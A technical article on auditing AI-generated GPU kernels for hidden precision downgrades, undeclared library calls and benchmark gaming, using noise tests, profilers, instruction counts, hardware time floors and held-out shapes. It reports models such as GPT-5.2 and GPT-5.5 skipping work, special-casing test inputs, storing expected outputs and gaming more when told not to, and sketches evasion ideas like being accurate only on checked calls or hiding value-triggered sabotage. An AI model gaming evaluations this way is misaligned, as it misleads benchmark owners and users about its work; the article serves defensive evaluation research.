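The program can pass the compute type with the library call or set a general mode beforehand. One older mode, now deprecated, allows FP16 arithmetic in FP32 products, but its name mentions only tensor cores, so a source scan for names of number formats wouldn't find it.

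If the contract forbids TF32, the harness can set the environment variable NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE to 0 before the program starts. According to the manual, this overrides the program's own settings and stops cuBLAS from using TF32 for FP32 work. The manual describes the variable only for TF32, so the harness still needs another check for conversion to FP16 or BF16.

A library can also lower precision when the calling code doesn't request it. For matrices with few rows and columns but long sums, cuBLAS may split each sum into parts. If the task has FP16 outputs and requires FP32 accumulation, the default mode may combine the parts in FP16. According to the manual, this can cause an overflow that wouldn't happen if the whole sum stayed in FP32, and cuBLAS has a flag to prevent this. A contract that requires FP32 accumulation should also require the flag, because without it an agent could break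 the rule with an ordinary library call.

Knowing the setting still isn't enough, because most of these settings allow the library to use reduced precision but don't require it. Intel's *Compute Modes* documents a log for its math library that lists the modes enabled for each call and the one used. In its example, the program had enabled both BF16 and TF32, and the library used BF16. AMD's *Data type support* describes a TF32 setting that can use native TF32 on two of the company's chip families, and emulated TF32 on one of them. A harness therefore has to check both the setting and the routine that the library launched.

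A profiler can record the name of each kernel that cuBLAS launches, and the name often hints at the precision. For example, "sgemm" is the traditional name for a single-precision (FP32) matrix product. But the name doesn't guarantee the precision, so a reviewer should confirm it by disassembling the kernel or counting its instructions.

Comparing exact results may also provide a quick test. NVIDIA states that a given version of cuBLAS returns identical bits in every run on the same type of GPU, as long as the program uses only one queue of GPU work. A harness could compute the product in each compute type and compare the results with the submission's output. If the output matches the TF32 result in every bit and differs from the FP32 result, the submission almost certainly used TF32. If the output matches none of the results, the test reveals little, because cuBLAS may have chosen a different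 algorithm for the same compute type.

### Checking whether a library did the work

Many benchmarks require the agent to write the kernel itself, so they must check whether its code calls a library instead. *KernelAudit*, by Li and colleagues, uses two methods to check this.

The first method covers operations that go through PyTorch. Its dispatcher, the part that sends each operation to the code that performs it, gives an audit a convenient place to observe and change them:

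1. The audit runs the submission, records its PyTorch operations and estimates how much work each one does.
2. It selects operations that may be doing the kernel's main job. One rule selects those of the same type as the reference's main operation if they do at least 5% of the reference's work of that type.
3. It runs the submission again on the same input but replaces the results of the selected operations with random noise of similar size and spread.
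4. If any element of the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the output depends on those operations. The submission fails if the contract forbids them.

The noise matters because a program can call a library for something harmless and discard the result. This would look the same as real delegation in a record of the calls alone.

The second method covers submissions that call a library without going through the dispatcher. The audit uses CUPTI to record every kernel launched on the GPU and compares their names with a list of 23,666 symbols from cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. It requires an exact match, and in one test it correctly ignored a handwritten kernel with a cuBLAS-style name.

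Li and colleagues applied these methods, along with output and timing tests, to 716 submissions. Most came from existing collections of generated kernels, but 60 were controls that deliberately called a library. The audit failed 397 submissions, passed 172 and was inconclusive for 147. The two library checks caught 52 of the 60 controls, and the output tests caught another four.

They then ran the same submissions through six validators, which are the acceptance tests of existing systems such as KernelBench. Among the submissions that a validator accepted and the audit reached a decision on, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. Each validator also rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the 172 submissions that had passed the audit. These rejections were false alarms if the audit was right.

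The library checks failed 313 submissions and the output tests failed 118, with some overlap. Of the 313, the noise test alone found 299, the list of names alone found six, and both found the other eight. The list added little here, but only the list can detect a direct call to cuBLAS.

The high failure rates depend heavily on the contract, in which Li and colleagues required every submission to do the core work itself. The original prompts for the two main collections didn't ban libraries outright. Using labels from human reviewers who allowed openly declared library calls, Li and colleagues estimate that 44% to 52% of the accepted submissions in those collections were defective, compared with 56% to 71% according to the audit. In a sample from all the collections, the audit failed about 96% of the submissions that the reviewers considered defective, but also about 37% of those they considered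 clean (both figures leave out undecided cases).

A simpler check measures the share of running time a submission spends in its own kernels. Li and colleagues tested a version that flagged submissions at or below 50%. In a sample with 34 cases of undeclared delegation, it found 33 but raised 48 false alarms, while *KernelAudit*'s library checks found 29 and raised 14 false alarms. The time check is useful for deciding which submissions to examine, but it raises too many false alarms to justify rejecting them by itself.

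The full audit is also cautious. When Li and colleagues used it to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved a kernel for only 62 (27%). Human reviewers found one of those kernels defective and hadn't reviewed another. The six validators supplied kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were defective. Much of the audit's low coverage came from missing evidence rather than proven faults.

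### Delegation is not the same as low precision

A submission can delegate all its important work to a library and keep full precision. In one audited submission, a handwritten feed-forward block from a language model, cuBLAS kernels accounted for 99.6% of the measured GPU time. Their names contained "sgemm", so they were probably ordinary FP32 matrix products. In verdicts that did not concern precision, all six validators accepted the submission, *KernelAudit* failed it, and both human reviewers considered it legitimate because its description had declared the library calls.

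Conversely, a kernel that the agent wrote itself can round everything to BF16 without calling any library. Both library checks would pass it, so only *KernelAudit*'s output tests could find the downgrade. Those tests caught two *CUDA-L1* submissions that returned FP16 where the reference returned FP32, though at least one validator had accepted each. These are the easiest cases to detect because the output has the wrong type. A kernel that converted its result back to FP32 would pass the type check.

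Delegation checks still help with precision because they find library calls, which tells a reviewer which settings to check. In another submission from *CUDA-L1*, the custom convolution failed to compile, so the program fell back on PyTorch's own convolution. Three of the six validators accepted the submission. PyTorch allows TF32 in convolutions by default, so a failed build can lower the precision without anyone intending it.

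*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write Triton kernels for 210 operations and applies three checks for delegation. A source scan looks for forbidden calls, a replay tests whether the Triton kernel matters, and on NVIDIA GPUs, a profiler confirms that Triton kernels ran.

For the replay, the harness runs the submission normally and stores the output. It then replaces the Triton kernel with a function that does nothing and runs the submission again. If the output is identical, the kernel contributed nothing to the result. This check caught a submission that defined a Triton kernel for a loss function but computed the loss with PyTorch's own version.

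Such a replay should fill the output memory with junk data before the second run. Otherwise, the program may receive the same block of memory with the correct answer still in it, and the harness would wrongly report that the kernel did nothing.

The replay can't show that the Triton kernel did all the computation. One submission used Triton for the element-by-element part of a Huber loss and PyTorch for the final sum or average. The replay would have passed this submission, because disabling the Triton kernel would have changed the output, but the source scan found the PyTorch call. *KernelAudit*'s noise test suits this case better than the replay because it disturbs the library's part of the computation instead of the agent's.

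The checks intercepted 13 submissions when six models had one attempt at each operation and 30 when they had up to five. Based on the published success rates, these were about 4% and 6%, respectively, of the kernels that had passed the output tests. Almost all the cases in the five-attempt test involved standard PyTorch operations, which are easy to call.

These checks don't detect low precision either. If a Triton kernel computes in TF32, disabling the kernel still changes the output, so the kernel passes the replay. It may also pass the output test. For matrix products, Zang and colleagues set the absolute tolerance to 0.0001 times the number of terms in each sum, or about 0.1 for 1,024 terms. If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounding them to TF32 typically causes an error of only about 0.01.

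### Counting instructions, and the problem of emulation

A disassembler shows every instruction that a kernel could execute, while a profiler shows which ones actually ran. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, can count the executed instructions of each type, including those inside library routines. Profiling slows the program down, so the harness should profile and time it in separate runs, and confirm that both runs loaded the same modules.

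The expected instruction count is the total number of multiply-adds divided by the number each instruction does. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 4096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-adds. The GPU executes each instruction for a group of 32 threads at once, so an FFMA does 32 multiply-adds. The HMMA in the listing above does 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048, and the TF32 version usually does 1,024 because it works on blocks half as deep.

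| Method | Main instruction | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | FFMA | 2,147 million |
| Plain TF32 | HMMA with TF32 inputs | 67 million |
| Emulation with three TF32 products | HMMA with TF32 inputs | 201 million |
| Plain BF16 | HMMA with BF16 inputs | 34 million |
| Emulation with nine BF16 products (BF16x9) | HMMA with BF16 inputs | 302 million |

If a kernel for this product executes 34 million HMMAs and almost no FFMAs, the tensor cores did the multiplication in BF16. A profiler can detect this without access to the source code, even if the output shows no error.

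The table also shows the main limit of inspecting instructions, which is that you can identify the format used but not how accurate the final result is. BF16x9 and a plain BF16 product use the same HMMA instruction, so you can't distinguish them by the instruction alone. Looking for casts to BF16 in the source has the same problem, since both contain them.

The HMMA count helps separate these cases, because a kernel that executes only 34 million HMMAs hasn't computed the nine products that BF16x9 needs. A count near 302 million is consistent with emulation but doesn't prove that the kernel multiplied the right parts or included all the products in the result. An agent could add useless products to a plain BF16 kernel to reach the expected count, but the kernel would then do as much tensor-core work as real emulation and lose most of the speed it gained from the downgrade.

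These numbers are for one particular instruction, and other GPUs use different block sizes. A benchmark's owner should therefore profile known kernels on the same GPU, including cuBLAS in each compute type, and compare submissions with them. The nine-to-one ratio should stay roughly the same as long as the kernels use blocks of the same size.

To confirm the emulation, a reviewer can follow the remainders through the machine code, as in the source. This is slow in a long listing, so it's sensible to start with an input that exposes the difference, such as the two-term dot product whose exact answer is 0.25.

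## Comparing measured speed with hardware limits

A harness already times every kernel, so comparing the measured speed with the chip's physical limits takes almost no extra work. This check doesn't require the source code or the compiled program.

The hardware time floor is the shortest time a given chip could take to do the required work at a given precision. Like the speed-of-light limit in *SOL-ExecBench*, it is the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time, each calculated at the chip's peak rate.

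If a kernel finishes in less than the minimum time the hardware needs at the declared precision, it used lower precision, skipped some of the work or was timed incorrectly. This holds however the agent wrote the code, because no code can make the arithmetic units exceed their peak rate.

### Floors for one matrix product

With FP32 inputs and outputs, the earlier 4096 × 4096 matrix product still requires 137 billion operations. Its memory traffic needs only about 0.06 milliseconds on an H100, so the arithmetic determines the minimum runtime at every precision considered below.

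NVIDIA lists peak rates for the H100 SXM of 67 trillion operations a second in FP32, 989 trillion in TF32 and 1,979 trillion in BF16. The TF32 and BF16 figures are for tensor cores and assume structured sparsity, where half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern and the hardware skips them. The peak for ordinary matrices is half the listed rate, according to an early table from NVIDIA (2022) that gives both. A check that used the listed TF32 rate would set the runtime floor at half its correct value and miss some violations.

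The floors for the ordinary rates are:

| Method | Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Matrix products needed | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 units | 67 | 1 | 2.05 ms |
| Emulation with BF16x9 | 989 | 9 | 1.25 ms |
| Emulation with TF32 | 495 | 3 | 0.83 ms |
| Emulation with FP16 | 989 | 3 | 0.42 ms |
| Plain TF32 | 495 | 1 | 0.28 ms |
| Plain BF16 or FP16 | 989 | 1 | 0.14 ms |
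| Plain FP8 | 1,979 | 1 | 0.07 ms |

Treating any FP32 result below 2.05 milliseconds as cheating is roughly right if the contract requires FP32 arithmetic throughout, but under an error rule it would reject legitimate kernels. For example, a kernel that takes 1 millisecond is too fast to have used the ordinary FP32 units, but it may be legitimate because three-product TF32 emulation can run that fast.

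Neither plain TF32 nor any of the emulation methods in the table could finish in 0.2 milliseconds. Unless a kernel with that measured time skipped work or the timer was wrong, it must have used 16-bit or narrower numbers without the extra products that restore accuracy.

FP16 emulation is the only emulation method in the table that could run in 0.5 milliseconds. Ootomo and Yokota's version works only for a limited range of input magnitudes, so a reviewer should test the kernel with inputs outside that range. A harness could store each method's minimum time and record which methods are too slow to explain each measured time.

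The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends this kind of check in *KernelBench v0.1*. It also suggests looking closely at kernels that come very near the floor without crossing it. The floor assumes that the tensor cores are never idle, that starting the kernel takes no time and that the kernel reads each input only once. Even well-optimized kernels usually take longer, so a time that close to the floor is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

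### Getting the floor right

The peak rate depends on the clock speed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives floors for the same matrix product on an H100 locked at 1,500 MHz, below its maximum of 1,980 MHz. Reducing the peak rates in proportion raised the TF32 floor from 0.28 to 0.37 milliseconds and the FP16 floor from 0.14 to 0.18 milliseconds.

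This scaling makes the floors slightly too high. According to NVIDIA, the H100 has 132 cores, and the tensor cores in each do 2,048 FP16 multiply-adds per clock cycle, twice as many as an A100's. At 1,980 MHz that comes to 1,070 trillion operations a second, 8% more than the published 989 trillion. The published rate therefore seems to assume a clock of about 1,830 MHz, and a legitimate kernel on a chip running faster than that could finish in less time than the floor. Hari and colleagues flag only kernels more than 10% below the floor. They chose this margin to allow for measurement noise, but it also just covers the 8% difference.

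The limits also depend on the exact model of the card. NVIDIA also sells an H100 NVL, which is slower than the SXM in FP32 (60 trillion operations a second) but has faster memory (3.9 terabytes a second instead of 3.35). A harness that applied the SXM's memory floor to an NVL card could flag legitimate kernels for being up to 14% too fast. *Atrex-Bench*, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), has a separate, versioned limit for each problem. Version numbers are sensible because correcting a limit can change whether an old result passes.

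Caching can also distort the comparison. The H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, so if a harness runs a kernel repeatedly on a small array, the data may stay there, and even a full-precision kernel can finish in less than the minimum time calculated from memory bandwidth. Emptying the cache before each run prevents this.

Very small problems have the opposite flaw, because kernel launch time can hide skipped work. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran in microseconds on an H100, and enlarged them to take 1 to 15 milliseconds. The ReLU problem, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The larger sizes were meant to make speedups more meaningful, and they also make floors more useful.

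### Honest ways to beat a floor

A time below the floor is proof of reduced precision only if the operation count is the true minimum, and some algorithms need fewer operations than the standard method. Strassen's method replaces eight products of half-size blocks with seven. If we ignore its extra additions, this lowers the FP32 floor from 2.05 to 1.79 milliseconds, and applying it twice lowers the floor to 1.57. So a kernel that takes 1.9 milliseconds could be using FP32 throughout. Demmel and colleagues' test with rows and columns of zeros can help identify such a kernel. The savings can be larger for convolutions, where a common form of Winograd's method reduces the number of multiplications for a 3 × 3 filter by a factor of 2.25.

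The inputs may also have a structure that saves work. If the first matrix is diagonal, each output needs one multiplication instead of 4,096. The kernel then only has to read the second matrix and write the result, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds. SOLAR, the tool Lin and colleagues use to calculate floors for *SOL-ExecBench*, would miss this shortcut because it uses only the inputs' shapes, not their values. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the floor as a signal to review both the kernel and the floor.

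One KernelBench problem always outputs zero. It multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself, and applies GELU, which maps zero to zero. Hari and colleagues often saw models skip the matrix product and just write zeros. They acknowledge that this is arguably a valid optimization, and they left the problem out of their evaluation. Comparing the runtime with a floor reveals that the kernel skipped the product, but whether that was allowed depends on the contract.

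A kernel can also use hardware that the floor doesn't account for. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) describes two programs submitted as CPU code that secretly ran their work on a GPU. A separate check of which devices were in use detected both.

One benchmark, with 722 problems for CPUs and GPUs, flags any speedup that the hardware couldn't deliver. It also scans the source code for suspicious actions, such as reading timers or loading code at run time. Together, these checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, about 0.5%, for a person to inspect. That is few enough to investigate every flag instead of rejecting kernels automatically.

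### When memory sets the limit

The floor is much weaker against downgrades in memory-bound operations. Suppose a kernel has to calculate the exponential of each number in a 16,384 × 16,384 FP32 array, then divide every result by the sum of them all. It can't write the final outputs until it knows the sum, so it has to go through the data twice. There is little arithmetic, so the time depends on how many bytes the kernel moves:

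| Method | Bytes moved per number | Shortest time on an H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|
| Store the exponentials in FP32 | 16 | 1.28 ms |
| Store the exponentials in BF16 | 12 | 0.96 ms |
| Read the inputs twice and recalculate the exponentials in FP32 | 12 | 0.96 ms |
| Store the exponentials in FP8 | 10 | 0.80 ms |
| Simple floor: read each input once and write each output once | 8 | 0.64 ms |

Storing the exponentials at half width saves a quarter of the time, but the kernel still takes much longer than the simple floor. Reducing the precision of intermediate results can't bring the time below that floor, because the floor is calculated for a kernel that stores none of them.

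SOLAR can tighten the floor on runtime by taking on-chip storage into account. The array takes up about 1.07 gigabytes, far more than the chip can hold, so a full-precision kernel has to move nearly 12 bytes per number. The resulting floor of about 0.96 milliseconds would expose the FP8 version but not the BF16 version, which takes as long as the full-precision kernel that recalculates the exponentials.

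Measuring memory traffic directly is more informative. If the machine code shows that the kernel stores the exponentials, and a profiler measures only two bytes written for each, the kernel has reduced their precision. Total traffic alone wouldn't be enough, since two of the methods in the table move 12 bytes.

### SOL-guided integrity checking

In March 2026, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA combined a floor with two other kinds of evidence. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts per problem. In some setups, the agents wrote in μCUTLASS, a small language that compiles into code for NVIDIA's CUTLASS kernel library. Some setups also had the agents use the floor to decide what to optimize.

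After the runs, the researchers applied three checks to the attempts:

1. A floor check flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the FP16 floor.
2. A language model read the code and the reference, along with a report listing the operations, bytes and main steps that the task should require. It labeled each attempt as having no issues, minor issues or gaming.
3. A script read the profiler's log and flagged attempts in which every GPU kernel came from a library.

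They kept only the attempts with no issues or minor issues. The report gives the reviewing model a description of the expected work, so the model can look for missing steps without a list of known tricks.

The checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts per setup, out of at most 2,360. These counts are approximate, because the paper also reports 345 library-only attempts for one GPT-5-mini setup. For GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS, excluding 306 attempts lowered the average speedup from 5.34 to 2.85.

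The floor check rarely flagged anything, because most of the gaming kernels weren't fast enough to trigger it. This is plausible, since a kernel that leaves out a bias addition, for example, still does the matrix product and takes a believable amount of time. The other two checks therefore caught most of the excluded attempts. Many of those attempts weren't wrong answers, since the library-only ones were valid programs that didn't contain a new kernel.

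Hari and colleagues also repeated the GPT-5-mini runs with instructions not to game the test or rely only on PyTorch. With μCUTLASS alone, attempts that used only PyTorch fell from 345 to 51, but cases of gaming rose from 50 to 95, so checks were still needed.

They used FP16 floors because their rules allowed reduced-precision arithmetic on FP32 problems, as long as the inputs and outputs stayed in FP32. An FP32 floor would have flagged permitted kernels. But with FP16 floors, the check misses every plain FP16 or BF16 downgrade. At their clock speed, it flags the 4096 × 4096 product only if it finishes in less than about 0.165 milliseconds. A kernel that rounds everything to FP16 and finishes in 0.25 milliseconds passes, although the ordinary FP32 units would need at least 2.7 milliseconds.

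The language model doesn't close this gap, because "minor issues" includes small differences in precision that stay within the tolerance. The exclusion counts are therefore weak evidence of how often agents lowered precision. A benchmark with a stricter contract can use the same three checks, but it needs a floor for the fastest method its contract allows.

### Slow kernels at reduced precision

A kernel can lower its precision and still take longer than the FP32 floor. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports 3.81 milliseconds for KernelBench's square matrix product in FP32, which is the same 4096 × 4096 problem. If an agent writes a plain BF16 kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds, it gets a speedup of about 1.5, and the check doesn't flag it because the FP32 floor is 2.05 milliseconds.

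How likely a reduced-precision kernel is to fall below the floor depends on how well it uses the hardware. A plain BF16 product falls below the FP32 floor once it reaches 7% of its peak rate, and a plain TF32 product does so at 14%. These thresholds are low, so the floor is a strong check on matrix products if the contract allows only FP32 arithmetic. If the contract also allows three-product TF32 emulation, the thresholds rise to 17% for BF16 and 33% for TF32. If an agent secretly computes a BF16 task in FP8, the threshold is 50%, because FP8 is only twice as fast.

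Many agent-written kernels are far from peak performance. Hari and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's kernels averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed when the model had neither μCUTLASS nor guidance from the floor. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the floor.

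Unlike a speed comparison, an instruction count can reveal reduced precision in a slow kernel, because a plain BF16 kernel executes the same number of tensor-core instructions whether it takes 0.2 milliseconds or 2.5.

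## Finding code that changes precision with its input

Output tests, timings and instruction counts cover only the calls that the harness makes. A kernel that switches precision based on its input may use FP32 in all of those calls and BF16 when a user runs it on different data.

### Honest and dishonest reasons to look at the input

Many fast kernels depend on the shape of their input, usually for good reasons. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel that loops over 64 channels, the number in the test. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps in a row and keep the intermediate values in registers instead of slower memory. The researchers expect a variable loop limit to lose much of this benefit.

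The same technique becomes a fault if the contract covers more shapes. GPT-5.5's vision transformer kernel adds up at most 128 terms, which is correct for the test. The reference's default vector length is 512, and at that length the kernel would leave out three-quarters of the terms in each sum. Zhang and colleagues accept the kernel because their benchmark fixes the shapes. A limit like this would violate the sample contract for matrix products, which covers every size up to 16,384. But it would be an ordinary bug, and a single test at another size would probably expose it.

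A more worrying kind of code is accurate only on the calls the harness checks. It contains both a correct method and a faster, less precise one, and chooses between them based on something that differs between checked and unchecked calls. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which skipped its work at the test's exact dimensions, shows that models do write conditions aimed at a test. Using such a condition to lower precision is still hypothetical.

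### A library that chooses its precision from the data

Switching precision based on the input's values can also be legitimate, as in cuBLAS's emulation of FP64 matrix products. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) explains how the library sets the number of bits.

The method cuts each number into 8-bit slices. Integers have no exponent, so all the numbers in a row share one scale, and a small number next to a large one needs extra bits to keep its digits. For one output, which combines a row x with a column y, the library calculates

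extra bits = (largest exponent in x) + (largest exponent in y) − (largest exponent among the products) + 1

Suppose x and y both contain 2^20 and 1, in that order. The products of matching entries have exponents 40 and 0, so the formula gives 20 + 20 − 40 + 1 = 1 extra bit. The product of the two small numbers is so small beside 2^40 that its last digits don't matter. If y has the opposite order, both products are 2^20, and the formula gives 20 + 20 − 20 + 1 = 21 extra bits. With the 53 significand bits of FP64, the first case needs 54 bits, or seven slices, and the second needs 74 bits, or ten slices. The work grows with the square of the number of slices, so the second case takes about twice as much.

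The library uses the largest number of bits that any output needs. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so the library estimates it from blocks of numbers, using a method that never gives too few bits. It also checks for infinities and undefined values, which the emulation can't handle, and runs native FP64 when emulation would be unsafe or slower. Schwarz and colleagues report that all this adds less than 10% to the running time.

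This switch is legitimate because it changes the method to keep the accuracy the same across inputs. Schwarz and colleagues call earlier emulation methods unsafe because the user has to choose a fixed number of slices, which may be too few if the inputs vary widely in magnitude. A kernel with a fixed number of slices has no branch for a reviewer to find, but it can be accurate on the test inputs and inaccurate on others.

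Users can also override the automatic choice. NVIDIA reports that Quantum Espresso, a materials-science program, ran 1.5 times faster with the automatic choice and nearly 3 times faster when users fixed the precision at 39 bits. The results still agreed to 12 digits, so this may be a sensible choice for that program. An agent that did the same in a task requiring FP64 accuracy would be downgrading the precision.

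The speed of emulation may also depend on the data. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* is a project to measure how speed varies with the range and exponents of the inputs. Until it has results, a benchmark should time emulated kernels on both easy and difficult inputs.

A reviewer shouldn't reject a kernel just because it has a branch that depends on the input. The useful test is to run inputs that take each side of the branch and check whether the results meet the contract.

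### When a switch earns a higher score

An agent's score depends on what the harness does with each call:

| The harness | Effect of lower precision on the score |
|---|---|
| Times the call and checks its output | Raises it, unless the check rejects the output |
| Only times the call | Raises it, with no risk |
| Only checks the output | Can't raise it, and may reduce it to zero |
| Does neither | None |

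The best strategy is therefore to be accurate in the checked calls and fast in the timed ones. This works only if the code can distinguish them, which many harnesses allow. A harness may time large matrices but check only small ones, because an FP64 reference is slow to compute. It may also finish all its checks before it starts timing. In the "one-time correctness" exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, submissions relied on this kind of difference to skip the work after the first check.

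The earlier matrix product takes 10 milliseconds in FP32 and 2 milliseconds in TF32. A kernel that uses FP32 in every checked call and TF32 in every timed call gets a speedup of 5, and no output test can reject it, whatever its tolerance.

The solution is to check the outputs of the timed calls. The harness should prepare fresh inputs for these calls, with the same shapes and distribution as in the other tests, and store all the outputs. After stopping the clock, it picks some of the calls at random and compares their outputs with the reference. Because the harness picks these calls after they have run, the kernel can't treat them differently and has to be accurate in every timed call. The inputs and outputs usually fit in GPU memory. For 4096 × 4096 matrices in FP32, 100 calls take up about 20 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100.

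If the harness times only the test shapes, lower precision on other shapes doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't favor it. A kernel that is accurate on the test shapes but inaccurate on others has more likely been overfitted to the test. This defect can hurt users just as much, but it's weak evidence of cheating.

Checking the timed calls wouldn't have caught the ReLU kernel, because its shortcut gave correct answers for the positive test inputs. Zhang and colleagues caught it by running the kernel on negative inputs of the same shape. The timed inputs therefore need to be as varied as the inputs the contract covers.

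### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a switch affects a share p of all uses, and the harness draws N independent tests from the same distribution as those uses. The chance that every test misses the switch is

(1 − p)^N

For p = 1% and N = 299, this is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so there is a 95% chance of at least one hit. The required number of tests is roughly 3 / p:

| Share of uses affected | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
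|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Benchmarks usually run far fewer tests. If a kernel switches to lower precision on 1% of inputs, KernelBench's five random inputs would trigger the switch about 5% of the time, and the 20 tests in the sample contract would trigger it 18% of the time. That many tests is enough to catch a kernel that always computes in BF16, but not one that does so occasionally.

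A test can also trigger the reduced precision without detecting it. If the output test detects the lost digits in only half of the affected calls, the share of calls that reveal the problem falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the harness needs 598 tests instead of 299. Inputs that reveal rounding clearly, such as the two-term dot product, make missed detections less common.

*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that the developers of *CUDA-L1* now compare each kernel with the reference on 1,000 random inputs. This would probably catch a switch to lower precision that depends on the input's values and affects 1% of inputs. But if all the inputs have the same shape, a branch that lowers precision for other shapes never runs, however many inputs are tested.

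Martínez and Sorensen also point out that a kernel could run different code when a particular hidden value appears in its input. If the trigger is a single FP32 bit pattern in a single position, and all patterns are equally likely, one in 4.3 billion inputs would set it off. The harness would need about 13 billion tests to be likely to catch it. However, a trigger that rare doesn't improve a benchmark score, because it almost never occurs in a timed call. It is therefore much more of a concern for sabotage than for agents chasing speed.

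### Held-out shapes

A harness can test for switches based on shape by using held-out shapes, which the agent doesn't know while it's writing the kernel. The harness draws these shapes only after the agent has submitted its final code and the harness has recorded a fingerprint of it, so the agent can't write special cases for them. Once the agent has seen results for those shapes, the next submission needs new ones.

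One of the twelve contract classes in Veit's *Kernel Contracts* covers kernels that claim to support a range of shapes. It requires the kernel to meet its other obligations at every shape in that range, and the test procedure must include shapes outside the published benchmark. A violation shows up as a kernel that stays within the tolerance at the published shapes but exceeds it at others.

Veit applies this clause to the AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing agent from Sakana AI, using facts from a later study by Lange and colleagues. Some generated kernels passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting loopholes, for example by storing the expected output for a particular input. When Lange and colleagues excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average speedup over 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

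Veit concludes that the contract was incomplete and that testing held-out shapes would have exposed the stored outputs. That is convincing, but the same study lists exploits that don't depend on shape. Some kernels left out operations that had no effect on the result, so they could be correct at every size. Others relied on assumptions about the network's weights, and the harness has to change the weights to catch those.

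Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed in their hidden tests because, they argue, testing other shapes would penalize honest specialization and would miss the ReLU kernel, which ran correct code at every shape but one. Both points are right for a benchmark that specifies only one shape. If the contract covers a range of shapes, a kernel has to work for all of them, and specializing for some is legitimate as long as the rest get a correct version.

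Testing random shapes alone wouldn't be enough under the sample contract, which allows 16,384 sizes for each of three dimensions, or about 4.4 trillion combinations. A switch that applied when k was above 8,192 would affect half of them, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million times. But they would almost certainly miss a switch that applied only to 4096 × 4096 matrices. The test set has to include that shape because the harness times it.

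Uniform random sizes also include few small matrices, since fewer than 1% of the sizes up to 16,384 are below 128. It's better to pick a power of two at random and then a size near it. Sizes just above and below a kernel's natural limits are also worth testing separately. In one of Veit's examples, an attention kernel supports vectors of length 64, 128 and 256, and the procedure tries 63, 64, 65 and so on. At an unsupported length, the kernel has to report an error instead of returning a wrong answer. This gives honest agents a simple way to write specialized code, by declaring which shapes it supports and rejecting the rest.

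### Running every branch and compiled variant

A reviewer who can read a branch's condition can construct an input that satisfies it, so a branch that would take 13 billion random tests to trigger can be triggered with one. The reviewer can list every condition that depends on the input's shape or values, build an input for each outcome, and run the usual output tests on each input. The reviewer can then check the harness's log of launched kernels to see whether the intended branch ran. If nobody can find an input that reaches a branch, and the reviewer hasn't determined the branch's arithmetic by reading it, the verdict under the sample contract is "unverified".

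The reviewer needs to cover every kernel, library call and precision setting that the program can choose, rather than every path through the code. That list is usually much shorter, since 20 independent yes-or-no conditions give about a million paths.

An autotuner can select code based on the input shape without a branch in the source. It compiles several variants of a kernel, times them on the current shape and keeps the fastest. Another of Veit's contract classes requires the harness to run every variant and compare the results, with a relative tolerance of 0.0001.

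Autotuning could lower precision without anyone intending it. Martínez and Sorensen note that on recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton's built-in matrix product uses TF32 for FP32 inputs unless the programmer requests full precision. They tested five generated kernels that left this setting alone. All five failed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001, and all five passed at 0.0001 with full FP32 turned on. With TF32, the smallest tolerances the kernels could pass were between 0.0007 and 0.0009, close to the earlier estimate for masked TF32 inputs and far above the one for rounded inputs, so the hardware was probably truncating.

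If an autotuner could choose the precision setting, it would tend to select TF32 wherever TF32 was faster, so the precision could change from one input shape to the next. Comparing the autotuner's variants with each other would reveal this, but not a downgrade that they all shared, so the harness should also compare each variant with an FP64 reference.

### Testing a kernel inside a real program

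Every sampling argument depends on the test inputs resembling real ones. One way to achieve this is to put the kernel into the program that will use it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, built 31 tasks from changes that developers had made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two frameworks for running language models. The generated kernel replaces the developers' version and goes through up to three kinds of test:

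- the project's own unit tests, which run the kernel by itself
- an accuracy test, which runs a whole AI model on a standard benchmark
- a speed test, in which a separate program sends requests and measures how long the responses take

Across five language models, generated kernels passed all unit tests in 43% of cases but succeeded overall in only 19%. Fewer than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests kept the AI model's accuracy. The rest of the gap comes from kernels that failed because they made responses more than about 2% slower.

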